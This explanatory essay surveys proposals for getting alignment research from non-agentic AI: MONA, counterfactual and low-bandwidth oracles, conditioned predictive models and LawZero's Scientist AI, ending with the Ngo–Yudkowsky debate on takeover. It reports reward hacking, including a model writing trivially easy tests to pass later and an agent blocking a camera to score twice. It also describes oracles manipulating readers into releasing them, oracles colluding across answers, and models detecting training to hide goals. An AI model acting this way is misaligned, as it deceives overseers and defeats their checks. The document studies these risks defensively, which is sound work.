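Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way for people to supply the foresight during training in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a series of actions its designers would not have wanted. For example, an early action might weaken the test that the system will face later.

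In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s<sub>i</sub>* that maximises

r(s<sub>i</sub>, a) + E[ Σ<sub>j>i</sub> γ<sup>j−i</sup> r(s<sub>j</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) ]

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the average total of all later rewards, with a factor γ that can give distant ones less weight. Because of the second term, an action can earn credit for making later rewards easier to get, even if nobody understands how it does so. MONA removes that term and trains the system to maximise

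r<sup>I</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a)

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is a judge's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The judge makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only when the judge can foresee those benefits. For example, a judge who understands microscopes can reward the first stage of building one.

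One of their experiments resembles a problem in automated alignment research, where an AI may help design the tests that it must later pass. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in ordinary English. It first wrote ten tests for a solution and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. The first reward did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered, so the model could earn more reward by writing tests that were correct but trivially easy.

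Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to do this. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, Farquhar and colleagues gave the same rewards, but training no longer credited the tests with the reward that the program earned later. The model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. They repeated each method ten times. The setting was artificial, with only two steps, and they had told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave training room for improvement. Still, only the training method differed, so the experiment isolates its effect well.

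MONA suits research better than a ban on seeing results would. The system may read the outcome of one experiment before choosing the next, so it does not need a plan with billions of branches. Training gives it no credit for steering later outcomes, and the judge's approval must not depend on those outcomes either. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let the judge's approval depend on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the hacking returned. That restriction is awkward in science, where it is natural to judge whether an experiment was a good idea by its results.

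The method also limits quality to what the judge can foresee. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human judge would have approved it in advance. They prove that MONA finds the best possible behaviour with ideal foresight, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how well the expert would do from each point onwards. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a related condition for step rewards in general, which is that the actions earning the most total step reward must also be among the best for the final outcome. It also says that a score based only on the latest result can overlook earlier evidence that changes the value of an action. A judge of experiments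 would therefore have to consider the whole project.

It is still unclear how much quality would suffer with a less than ideal judge. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits a simulated task in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, agents trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and an ideal judge, they never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal judge with trained models. The best version didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and he thinks the agents mostly hadn't learned enough. The result is therefore weak evidence that trained judges are inadequate, but it does show that an agent may not cheat simply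 because it isn't competent.

The work is also slower, because someone has to judge every step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval for a step could come from a prediction market or even a whole research project, which is practical only in training and only for some steps. Longer steps need fewer judgements, but MONA doesn't prevent harmful behaviour within a step, and the system still has a reason to make a bad step look good to the judge. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the judge to evaluate accurately. MONA could help make a research assistant safer, but it offers almost no protection to people who want the whole solution at once, because a complete training recipe returned in one answer would be one enormous step.

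### Whether people would settle for oracles

These replies suggest that research done only by answering questions would be slower or less inventive, but none of them shows that it is impossible. Many arguments for agents are about whether agents are more efficient, which is a separate question from whether research needs them. If agents are only more efficient, it might still be an excellent plan to build an oracle and ask it how to cope with other people's agents.

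Gwern makes a strong case that agents have an economic advantage over tools. He writes that people want to be at their destination, not to get directions to it. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that reinforcement learning had trained to consider later effects. A lead researcher on the project called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, influences traffic through the drivers who follow it. Google earns money when people use Maps and is doubtless testing changes that might increase that use, so Gwern suspects that the whole system is better described as an agent. In Gwern's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler expected narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

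Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, argued that competition is no reason to give up on oracles. He assumed for the sake of argument that people could make an honest, non-manipulative oracle, and asked only whether it would be worth having. If it was too weak, he wrote, they could ask it to help build a stronger one or design a safe agent. He argued that some more powerful and less safe design would always tempt people, so society would have to agree to stop somewhere, and oracles would already provide many of the benefits of advanced AI.

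Byrnes also thought that oracles would make such an agreement easier to keep. A rule that AGIs may only display pixels on a screen is simple, and outside inspectors might be able to check it, while a rule allowing only agents with sufficiently low impact would be vague and hard to enforce. A rogue employee could also probably remove a safe agent's restrictions quite easily, but turning an oracle into an agent might take more technical work. His last argument, which he said he hated, was that oracles might only have to last until better ideas replaced everyone's current thinking about AI.

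Commenters replied that keeping a human formally in charge may make little practical difference. They also said that a company that had profited from each earlier upgrade would insist the next one was still narrow AI. Byrnes accepted that his comparison would be pointless if neither kind of agreement was possible. In 2022 he added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

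His argument about the technical barrier has held up least well, because developers can easily turn a language model into an agent. The rule about pixels is still clearer than a rule about low impact, though it would also forbid the AI agents that many developers now plan to use for alignment research. Bootstrapping is the reply that matters most for solving alignment on demand, and it does not require everyone else to give up agents. But if people stay in the loop while they build each new oracle, as Byrnes proposed, their involvement slows the work in every generation.

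## Designs for systems that answer without pursuing goals

People who accepted the slower pace of asking questions would still need a system that does not choose its answers based on how they would affect readers. Researchers have proposed several such systems. Some proposals change what the system is rewarded for, one has it predict what human researchers would write, and another has it only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Asking each system for a solution to alignment shows its strengths and weaknesses most clearly.

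### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent agent that maximises its reward, and that it could write at least one message that would get its readers to release it. Once free, it could collect the largest reward possible. The paper keeps the oracle's goal but arranges the rewards so that influencing readers would not help the oracle achieve it.

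Their counterfactual oracle answers questions about things that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. After the oracle has written its answer, a random device decides what happens to it. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. Occasionally the device triggers an "erasure". In that case nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward rule is

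R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o)

Here *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value and *S* is a score for accuracy. I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. *S* has to be a "proper scoring rule", meaning a forecaster gets the highest score on average by reporting its honest expectation.

Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody hears a forecast. A public forecast attracts investors and customers, so the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because publishing that forecast would make it true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

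Suppose the chance of an erasure is 1%, and the oracle's score after an erasure is 100 minus the squared error. In the other 99 cases out of 100, it scores zero whatever it writes. Answering 6 gives an average score of 0.01 × 100 = 1, while answering 10.5 gives 0.01 × (100 − 20.25), or about 0.8. Persuading readers to release the oracle doesn't raise its score either, because its episode has ended by the time they see the message.

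The oracle therefore describes what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people usually do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies under the rule above. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased, and its error in those rounds fell to zero. It still made errors in the other rounds because companies earned 30% more than forecast when the forecast was public.

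For some questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody heard the oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks. A good warning leads people to prevent the harm, which makes the prediction false. An oracle whose predictions had to be right after people heard them would therefore have a reason to withhold the warning.

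However, training this design takes many questions. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in an imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

Operators also have to avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicted that they would, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. One group could follow this rule, but it would be hard to impose on everyone. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that the existence of one oracle would suggest that others could exist.

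The request "Give us a solution to alignment" has no correct answer that a machine can look up later. The operators could turn it into a forecast by asking for the report that a certain group of researchers will publish in ten years. After an erasure, the group would have to work for ten years without help so that the automatic system could compare their report with the oracle's answer. This gives the oracle the right incentive, but its answer would be only as good as what those researchers would have found by themselves, and if they would have failed, the accurate answer would be a report of their failure.

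Alternatively, after each erasure, an automatic system could build the AI that the oracle's recipe describes and test it. The score would then measure the solution directly. But the answer would have large effects even though nobody read it, because it would become a running AI. A recipe for an AI that takes control of its own test could earn a perfect score. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee depends on a scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate, but here the oracle would design the AI that the scorer has to examine.

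### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a list of answers that people believe are safe, which in the extreme case is just "yes" and "no". People act on the answer and reward the oracle according to what happens, so this oracle does choose its answers for their effects, and the restricted list is its only safeguard.

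The reward must cover one answer at a time, because an oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose people consider any five-bit message safe but want to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask two oracles for half of the answer each, and cannot check the first half before they see the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

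A training recipe for an aligned AI would be far too long for such a list, but the oracle could choose between research projects that people had already described. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project it picks and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The comparison is needed because funding helps almost any project, so success alone would prove little. The judges can use their own opinion of which project did better. A clever oracle would then pick the project that would impress the judges, which in alignment research may not be the one that makes AI safer.

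Progress would also be slow. One commenter on Wentworth's argument guessed that singling out a good plan takes between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. At ten bits an answer, that would take 100 to 10,000 questions, and each question would require funding and comparing two projects.

### Predicting what a researcher would write

A predictive model avoids the problem of scoring a solution because its developers have already trained it on existing text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people might safely use a language model if it is a model of the world that predicts what would appear in its data. The paper compares the process that collects the data to a camera. The model uses its picture of the world to predict what the camera will show next, and a prompt is evidence about which world the camera is in. Given the first page of a report, the model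 continues with the text most likely to follow in a world that contains such a page.

To get alignment research from a predictive model, people would write a prompt implying that good researchers had already done it, such as one formatted as a 2050 post on an alignment forum. Hubinger and colleagues tried simpler prompts on GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When the heading presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the output began by announcing a full solution and continued with generalities. Both continuations are reasonable predictions, since documents with such titles rarely contain a full solution.

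Putting a future date on the text may not help. GPT-3.5 seemed to write from the present anyway, and one version of it often classified news articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic. Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably correct this, for example by labelling the training text with its date and source.

A greater danger appears when the model is good enough to ask who could have written such a text. If a real solution to alignment appeared next year, the author might well be an AI. Bayes' rule shows how strongly the request itself can favour that explanation:

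P(AI | text) / P(human | text) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(text | AI) / P(text | human)]

The more ambitious the request, the more likely the model is to imitate an AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a 1% probability that an AI wrote any given research report, and that a complete solution is 10,000 times more likely to come from an AI than from a human. The odds that an AI wrote it are then (0.01 / 0.99) × 10,000, or about 101 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. If the text were only 100 times more likely to come from an AI, the probability would be about 50%. For a routine literature review that either could have written equally well, it would stay at 1%.

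Some of the AIs that might have written the text would be misaligned, and they might publish a false solution to manipulate its readers. The model would then output its best guess at that false solution. It could do this without any goals of its own, and even if no such AI exists, because it only has to assign some probability to one existing. The model does not have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow.

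Their evidence that models reason about authors in this way is weak. GPT-3.5 ended one essay on the future of AI with a line crediting it to "an AI writer", but the model had been further trained as an assistant, which may explain the line. Bayes' rule describes what an ideal predictor would do, and a real model may only approximate it. Still, anyone who hopes to get a superhuman answer from a predictive model is relying on it to predict well.

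Hubinger and colleagues consider many ways to keep the imagined author human. People could train the model only on old text, or describe a world where AI development has stopped because the chip factories were destroyed, or because of a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survived. Such stories make it less likely that somebody builds a dangerous AI later, but not that one already exists in secret. Such an AI could fake whatever evidence the prompt describes. If the model gives this secret AI a probability of 1 in 1,000, then any prompt that would otherwise be less likely than that is probably the AI's work. An elaborate story can therefore be so improbable that the model will probably predict an AI author instead of a human one.

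People could also ask for less by dividing the research into pieces that a human might plausibly finish in a short time and having the model predict each piece separately. But they could not safely put the results into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is itself a sign that an AI wrote it. This rules out much of the work in which each step depends on the last. Running many predictions in parallel is also risky. If each has an independent 1% chance of imitating a malign AI, people should expect about one in every hundred to do so.

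Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful prompting might safely get a model to do whatever a conceivable group of humans could do, but no more. They advise against asking the model for a full solution to alignment before it can produce one, because asking would add danger without making the model more capable. If humans could solve alignment given enough time, a model within this limit could still be a very useful research assistant, though people would have to tell good predictions from malign ones.

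A prediction can also influence what it predicts. If investors follow a model's forecasts, a forecast that the market will rise or fall can make it do so. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the model will give. A model that selected the forecast most certain to come true would favour predictable futures. These could include futures in which people have died, since Hubinger and colleagues note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

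One remedy, taken from the counterfactual oracle, could be to describe a world in the prompt where people had promised to ignore the prediction if a random number generator produced a certain value. The prompt would then say that the generator had produced that value. But the model might assign a higher probability to a hidden AI having tampered with the generator than to the value having come up by chance. Other predictive models in that world might also predict its output and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the prompt would have to describe a world without any powerful AIs.

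### Estimating what is true

Predicting text means imitating authors, who have goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants an AI that explains what people write without imitating them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "Scientist AI". The design has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

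Suppose two theories of a disease fit the evidence, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If a drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, the Scientist AI should put its overall chance of working at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The theories' probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible each theory was beforehand with how well it predicted the data.

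Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking that a system built to understand is safer than one built to act. First, an agent trained for reward may learn to take the reward directly, as a grown bear can take a fish from its trainer's hand without doing the trick. A system that only has to explain a fixed set of data gains nothing from changing the world. Second, the explaining system's training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should bring its answers closer to honest ones, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal gets better at exploiting the error as its computing power grows.

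They want to use the system to help human scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and to do the research needed to build superintelligent AI more safely. They consider the last of these particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. They also argue that a system which gives probabilities can design experiments without reinforcement learning. A standard way to do this is to rank experiments by expected information, meaning how much each would reduce uncertainty about the theories on average:

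Expected information = H(theory) − E[ H(theory | result) ]

*H* measures uncertainty in bits. If a model behaves well in tests and researchers think it equally likely to be honest or scheming, they start with one bit of uncertainty. An experiment that gives a positive result 90% of the time for a schemer and 10% of the time for an honest model removes 0.53 bits of that uncertainty on average. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it removes only 0.03 bits. A short program could do this calculation from the Scientist AI's probabilities, and people could run the best experiment. But building a new instrument would score badly when experiments are ranked one at a time, as Hassoon and Dredze found.

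*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the proposal an architectural bet. It will succeed if developers can use growing capability to produce better explanations without also producing agency.

### The safety case of 2026

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing the Scientist AI. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI contained no equations, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied a mathematical argument for the Predictor.

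To keep the Predictor from absorbing human goals and errors, the developers plan to rewrite its training data so that measurements, proofs and the results of running code appear as facts, and everything else appears as a record of who said what. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them. The Predictor would learn that many people make the claim, and would have to infer separately whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting has to achieve, but do not give a complete procedure for it.

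The other main requirement is "consequence invariance", which means that training must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer predicting the World Cup, who could forecast that his own team will lose and then play badly to make the forecast come true. Training that meets this requirement gives the Predictor no reason to influence events to match its forecasts.

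The Predictor still has to handle forecasts that change the events they predict. Suppose depositors withdraw their money from a bank if they hear that it will probably fail. The bank has a 5% chance of failing if the forecast is low and a 95% chance if it is high, so 5% and 95% are both accurate forecasts. The surrounding program therefore asks what the chance of failure would be if the Predictor announced 5%, 95% or any other figure. Each of these questions has a definite answer. The program then chooses among the forecasts that would be accurate if announced. This choice may decide whether the bank survives, but it is made outside the network, by a rule that people have written and can inspect. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes the accuracy of such hypothetical answers as an open problem.

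The program also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the program has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the probability of certain harms. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a series of steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user this would cause harm, so the program withholds the answer.

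A Predictor might nevertheless acquire a hidden goal by accident and underestimate the harms that would serve it. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this with the inequality

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

The Predictors that the network could become fall into groups according to how well each fits the training objective. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the network's parameters are random. C<sub>bad</sub> limits how much training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R<sub>shell</sub> and 1,000 for C<sub>bad</sub>, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

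The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that need many coordinated errors. If a scheme required 30 false assurances of safety, and a random Predictor gave each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of all 30 would be 10<sup>−30</sup>. They expect training not to raise the share much, because it never rewards the harm.

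The errors might not be independent, however. A single goal-pursuing process inside the network could produce all 30, and training could strengthen that process if it also improved the Predictor's accuracy. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to either show up in the system's explanations for its estimates or cause a consistent pattern of errors that training penalises. They acknowledge that a network may have knowledge it cannot put into words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

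In a separate study at LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish random noise from dropout, a disturbance that developers sometimes use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect from its internal activity that it is in training, which would help it hide a goal until later. The study did not find a model using dropout this way.

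The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or agents that people build on top of a Predictor. The system is also still under construction. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and test the core components at scale.

### What a Scientist AI could say about alignment

The Predictor cannot respond to "give us a solution to alignment", because the request is neither true nor false. Something else has to propose a solution first. Fornasiere and colleagues use a generator for this, which produces hypotheses and arguments for the Predictor to assess. They think only the Predictor has to be neutral, since a misleading argument does little harm if the Predictor recognises it as misleading.

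Suppose the generator writes 10,000 training recipes. A program uses the Predictor to estimate, for each recipe, the probability that the resulting AI would accept being shut down, then displays the recipe with the highest estimate. Neither component needs to have goals, yet together they search for an outcome in the world. Wentworth's argument applies to the combination, because picking the highest estimate also tends to select recipes whose probability the Predictor overestimates. The advantage over a search inside a trained network is that people can read the program, choose what it looks for and stop it.

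The Predictor may also lack the evidence to help. Its safety guarantee is relative to what the data support, and no existing data describe an AI far more capable than any yet built. An honest Predictor might give every recipe a probability close to 50%. Experiments could improve these estimates, but the Scientist AI does not run any. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. People or an agent would therefore have to seek the evidence.

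Bengio seems increasingly willing to allow agents built with the Scientist AI. When Rob Wiblin asked in an interview whether the design was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed and said he could have explained it better. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions. If these extensions work, the Scientist AI would be more a trustworthy component for building agents than an alternative to them.

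People would also have to define "aligned". The Predictor treats a contested moral claim as a statement someone made, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that it will converge on moral truth. It could estimate whether an AI will obey a shutdown command, but people could not rely on it to decide when the AI ought to obey.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if a Scientist AI is feasible, people could also build an "Engineer AI" that designs a device and proves it safe enough, while conventional software checks the proof. The proof would still depend on the AI's model of the world. Engineers can compare much of that model with experience when the device is a bridge, but for a new kind of AI, the model would have to include a theory of how such systems learn, which is a large part of what people were trying to find out.

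Other critics doubt that the Scientist AI would work as a guardrail on other AIs, as its designers intend. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems implying that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. If the Scientist AI is as capable as the agent it guards, the argument continues, there is little reason to use the untrusted agent at all. This is a serious objection to relying on the guardrail, but if somebody else has already built the agent, an imperfect filter would be better than none. The objection matters less for alignment research in which people only ask the Scientist AI questions.

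*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in theory and in practice, and that if it succeeded, it would lead to the same kinds of failure as agentic AI. It also objects to the idea of an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself. This second objection was reasonable for the 2025 proposal, which suggested making predictions as if the AI did not exist or had no influence. Such predictions become less accurate as more people act on them. The 2026 version partly answers this objection by letting the Predictor forecast the effects of its own announcements, but it depends on hypothetical answers that nobody can yet guarantee.

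### Questions whose answers do not depend on being heard

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that a question is suitable for any question-answering system if the best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it. Questions about whether a theorem follows from certain axioms, or how a finished network responds to a given input, pass this test. Questions about the outcome of an election or the price of a share may fail it.

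Many questions in alignment research have answers that stay true after an oracle gives them. An oracle could report whether a proof about a network is valid, or predict how a planned training run will score on a fixed test, provided that nobody changes the run after hearing the prediction. Other answers may stop being true once people use them. If an oracle described the best test for scheming and people published the description, it could end up in the next model's training data, and that model might learn how to pass the test.

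The request for a complete solution fails the test, because how good a recipe is depends entirely on what happens when people follow it. People can avoid part of this difficulty by asking a conditional question: if developers followed this recipe exactly, would the resulting AI resist being shut down? The condition fixes what people do, so the answer no longer depends on how they react to it. A system without goals could in principle answer this question for one recipe after another, but somebody would still have to find recipes worth asking about, which is most of the work of producing a complete solution.

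## Whether the ability to solve alignment comes before dangerous agency

People would need a system that is good at research to find recipes worth asking about, and they can use only the systems that developers have learned to build. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith considers it plausible that people could get many of the benefits of superintelligent AI without building long-term planners that are vastly superhuman at almost everything. But a safe research system would come too late if dangerous agents existed before anyone could build it. In his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that much of his concern was about what happens first rather than what is possible in principle.

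### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo turned this into a challenge. Wentworth had argued that most plans that would cure cancer involve gaining power in ways that are bad for people. In the comments under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks and checking whether the argument still worked:

1. Win a chess game against a grandmaster.
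2. Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's.
3. Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.
4. Found a billion-dollar company.
5. Cure cancer.
6. Found a ten-trillion-dollar company.
7. Take over the USA.
8. Solve the alignment problem.
9. Take over the galaxy.

The argument has the same structure for all nine. Ngo thought it clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to concede that it worked for conquering the galaxy, meaning that a search for a system able to plan the conquest would very likely produce a misaligned agent. He wanted to know where in between the argument starts to hold, and why. Ngo said he did not understand Yudkowsky's intuitions about where to draw the line. He also found it suspicious that Einstein can do the things on the far side of that line but most people can't.

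One commenter answered that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and requires extensive interaction with the world. Ngo thought this made sense, but it did not explain why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than with tasks half as hard or ten times as hard.

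Nobody gave him a threshold, but another commenter suggested that once a task is hard enough, any AI that can do it can also think of ways to betray the people who built it. A special-purpose program might found a billion-dollar company just by trading shares well. But if the company had to sell a real product in an established industry, the AI would have to outwit its competitors, and could then easily realise that it could outwit humans in general. The commenter added that an AI might realise this and still be too weak to win.

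When Ngo asked what separates a chess player from a coloniser of galaxies, Yudkowsky answered that part of the difference is generality, which comes from being able to learn new subjects. A beaver builds dams with specialised abilities and never learns to build anything else. Yudkowsky thought an AI might design molecular machines with similarly specialised abilities, but not by default.

Alignment is second to last on Ngo's list, just before taking over the galaxy, which seems bad for anyone hoping to solve it with a harmless system. Ngo agreed that alignment is much harder than chess, but said it was an open question whether it is harder than killing everyone. A reader replied that killing everyone should be easy, because humans survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and atmospheres. But people would also resist. Another commenter imagined that alignment is only a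 little too hard for a small group of humans, while gaining power is very hard because others fight back. A mediocre AI might then solve alignment before it could help anyone gain much power. The commenter became less convinced while writing this, partly because it was unclear why alignment researchers would have managed to elicit this ability from the AI when everyone else had failed.

Soares expected dangerous agency to come first. An oracle that plans to build a mind with a clean, understandable design and clear objectives has to know how to design such minds. He expected this to take more advanced technology than building AIs that can do "crazy stuff", and asked why the world hadn't ended five years before such an oracle existed. He thought the first sufficiently good reasoner would come from an active system that had learned in a great many simple environments, not from a project to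 train a system that only writes plans.

Ngo was asking how agentic the first AI able to do each task would be, and he hoped that for at least one very important task it would not be very agentic. Some replies missed this question and said that a very powerful AI told to win at chess might seize computers or drug its opponent. Ngo answered that a highly intelligent, highly agentic AI would do undesirable things when given almost any task, so we learn little about the task from such examples.

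### Better at science than at power

Ngo's main reason for hope was that evolution optimised human brains very little for science and a great deal for surviving among rivals and gaining influence over them. He therefore expected an AI that matches Einstein at science to be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

Ngo later explained this in terms of comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one thing than at another. Someone watching evolution might have asked whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. They had not, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Ngo hoped that AIs would instead be relatively better at intellectual work such as mathematics than at taking over the world. He did not expect an AI that did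 groundbreaking science to be narrow by current standards, and he accepted that sufficiently general systems could take over easily even if it was not what they did best. But this might not be true of the first systems that were useful enough. He suggested that "agency" means something close to having a comparative advantage in taking over the world.

A commenter pointed out that humans may have conquered the world before proving the Riemann hypothesis because few of them were interested in proving it. A fairer test would compare how long humanity would take to do each if that were its main goal. This correction probably strengthens Ngo's case about AI, because developers deliberately train systems to do mathematics, programming and research but have no comparable programme for training them to seize power.

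Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo's claim about brains "in a certain broad sense", but said Ngo would keep overestimating how much easier the science was until he knew what the two abilities have in common. He argued that people who knew which mental tools they reuse to prove a theorem would find it more plausible that an AI good at theorems would become good at manipulating people. Ngo said that ignorance also creates a bias in the other direction, because people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any sentient being ought to both see and hear.

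Yudkowsky mentioned John von Neumann as an example of abilities arriving together. Von Neumann did outstanding work in mathematics, science and engineering, had political opinions, and helped develop the theory of utility functions. A reader objected that von Neumann overate, supposedly wrecked a car about once a year, and was then terrified of dying. His case suggests that great scientists tend to have broad abilities, but it is poor evidence that they pursue their goals consistently.

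Yudkowsky and Ngo both accepted that some AIs would be intelligent and fairly safe. Yudkowsky usually regards the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein as small, but he thought it mattered here. He thought an AGI at the village idiot level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world if Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about an AGI at the Einstein level, which Ngo wanted for alignment research.

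They also disagreed about whether the transition would be abrupt. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written in September 2021, Ngo expected Yudkowsky to say that a system which memorises patterns needs a sharp change in how it thinks before it can reason reliably about unfamiliar subjects, and that humans went through such a change. Ngo doubted that humans had, because their brains are very similar to chimpanzees' and the two species separated too recently for evolution to have produced a new kind of thinking. He thought chimpanzees had a fair amount of general intelligence but little pressure to apply it to technology, because they had almost no accumulated culture to learn from. AIs train on human culture from the start, so they would not get a sudden boost from it later.

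Two other participants questioned this. Beth Barnes found it plausible that predicting the world is more like influencing it than surviving in a chimpanzee society is like doing science. If so, an AI that is good at predicting the world would not be far from being good at influencing it. Carl Shulman noted that a small improvement in a skill can have a disproportionate effect when a mind has to apply it many times in a row. For example, a system that makes a fatal error on 1% of steps will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it will complete 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time.

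Shulman's examples included programming and engineering, but also strategy and persuasion. Fewer errors per step would make an AI better at both long research projects and long schemes. Even if each skill improved gradually, the research and the schemes could become feasible at about the same time, in which case people would get little benefit from the AI's comparative advantage in science.

### Between helping and taking over

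One reader of the dialogue argued that there must be a range of ability in which AI can do superhuman alignment research but can't carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky seemed to think that people could work productively on alignment research, but not on attempting a pivotal act directly. If humans can do the first and not the second, the same should be true of an AI slightly better than humans. The reader accepted that the range might be so narrow that AI would pass through it very quickly.

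This is a good argument that some such range exists, but it does not show that the research done in that range would be enough. People can work productively on a problem without being on course to solve it. An AI could also be too weak to protect the world and still strong enough to damage it. In defence of weaker systems, the reader made the related point that many safety methods give up some capability, so an unsafe AI may become dangerous at a level where a safe one could not yet perform a pivotal act. This gives someone hoping to use such an act a reason to seek help with alignment first.

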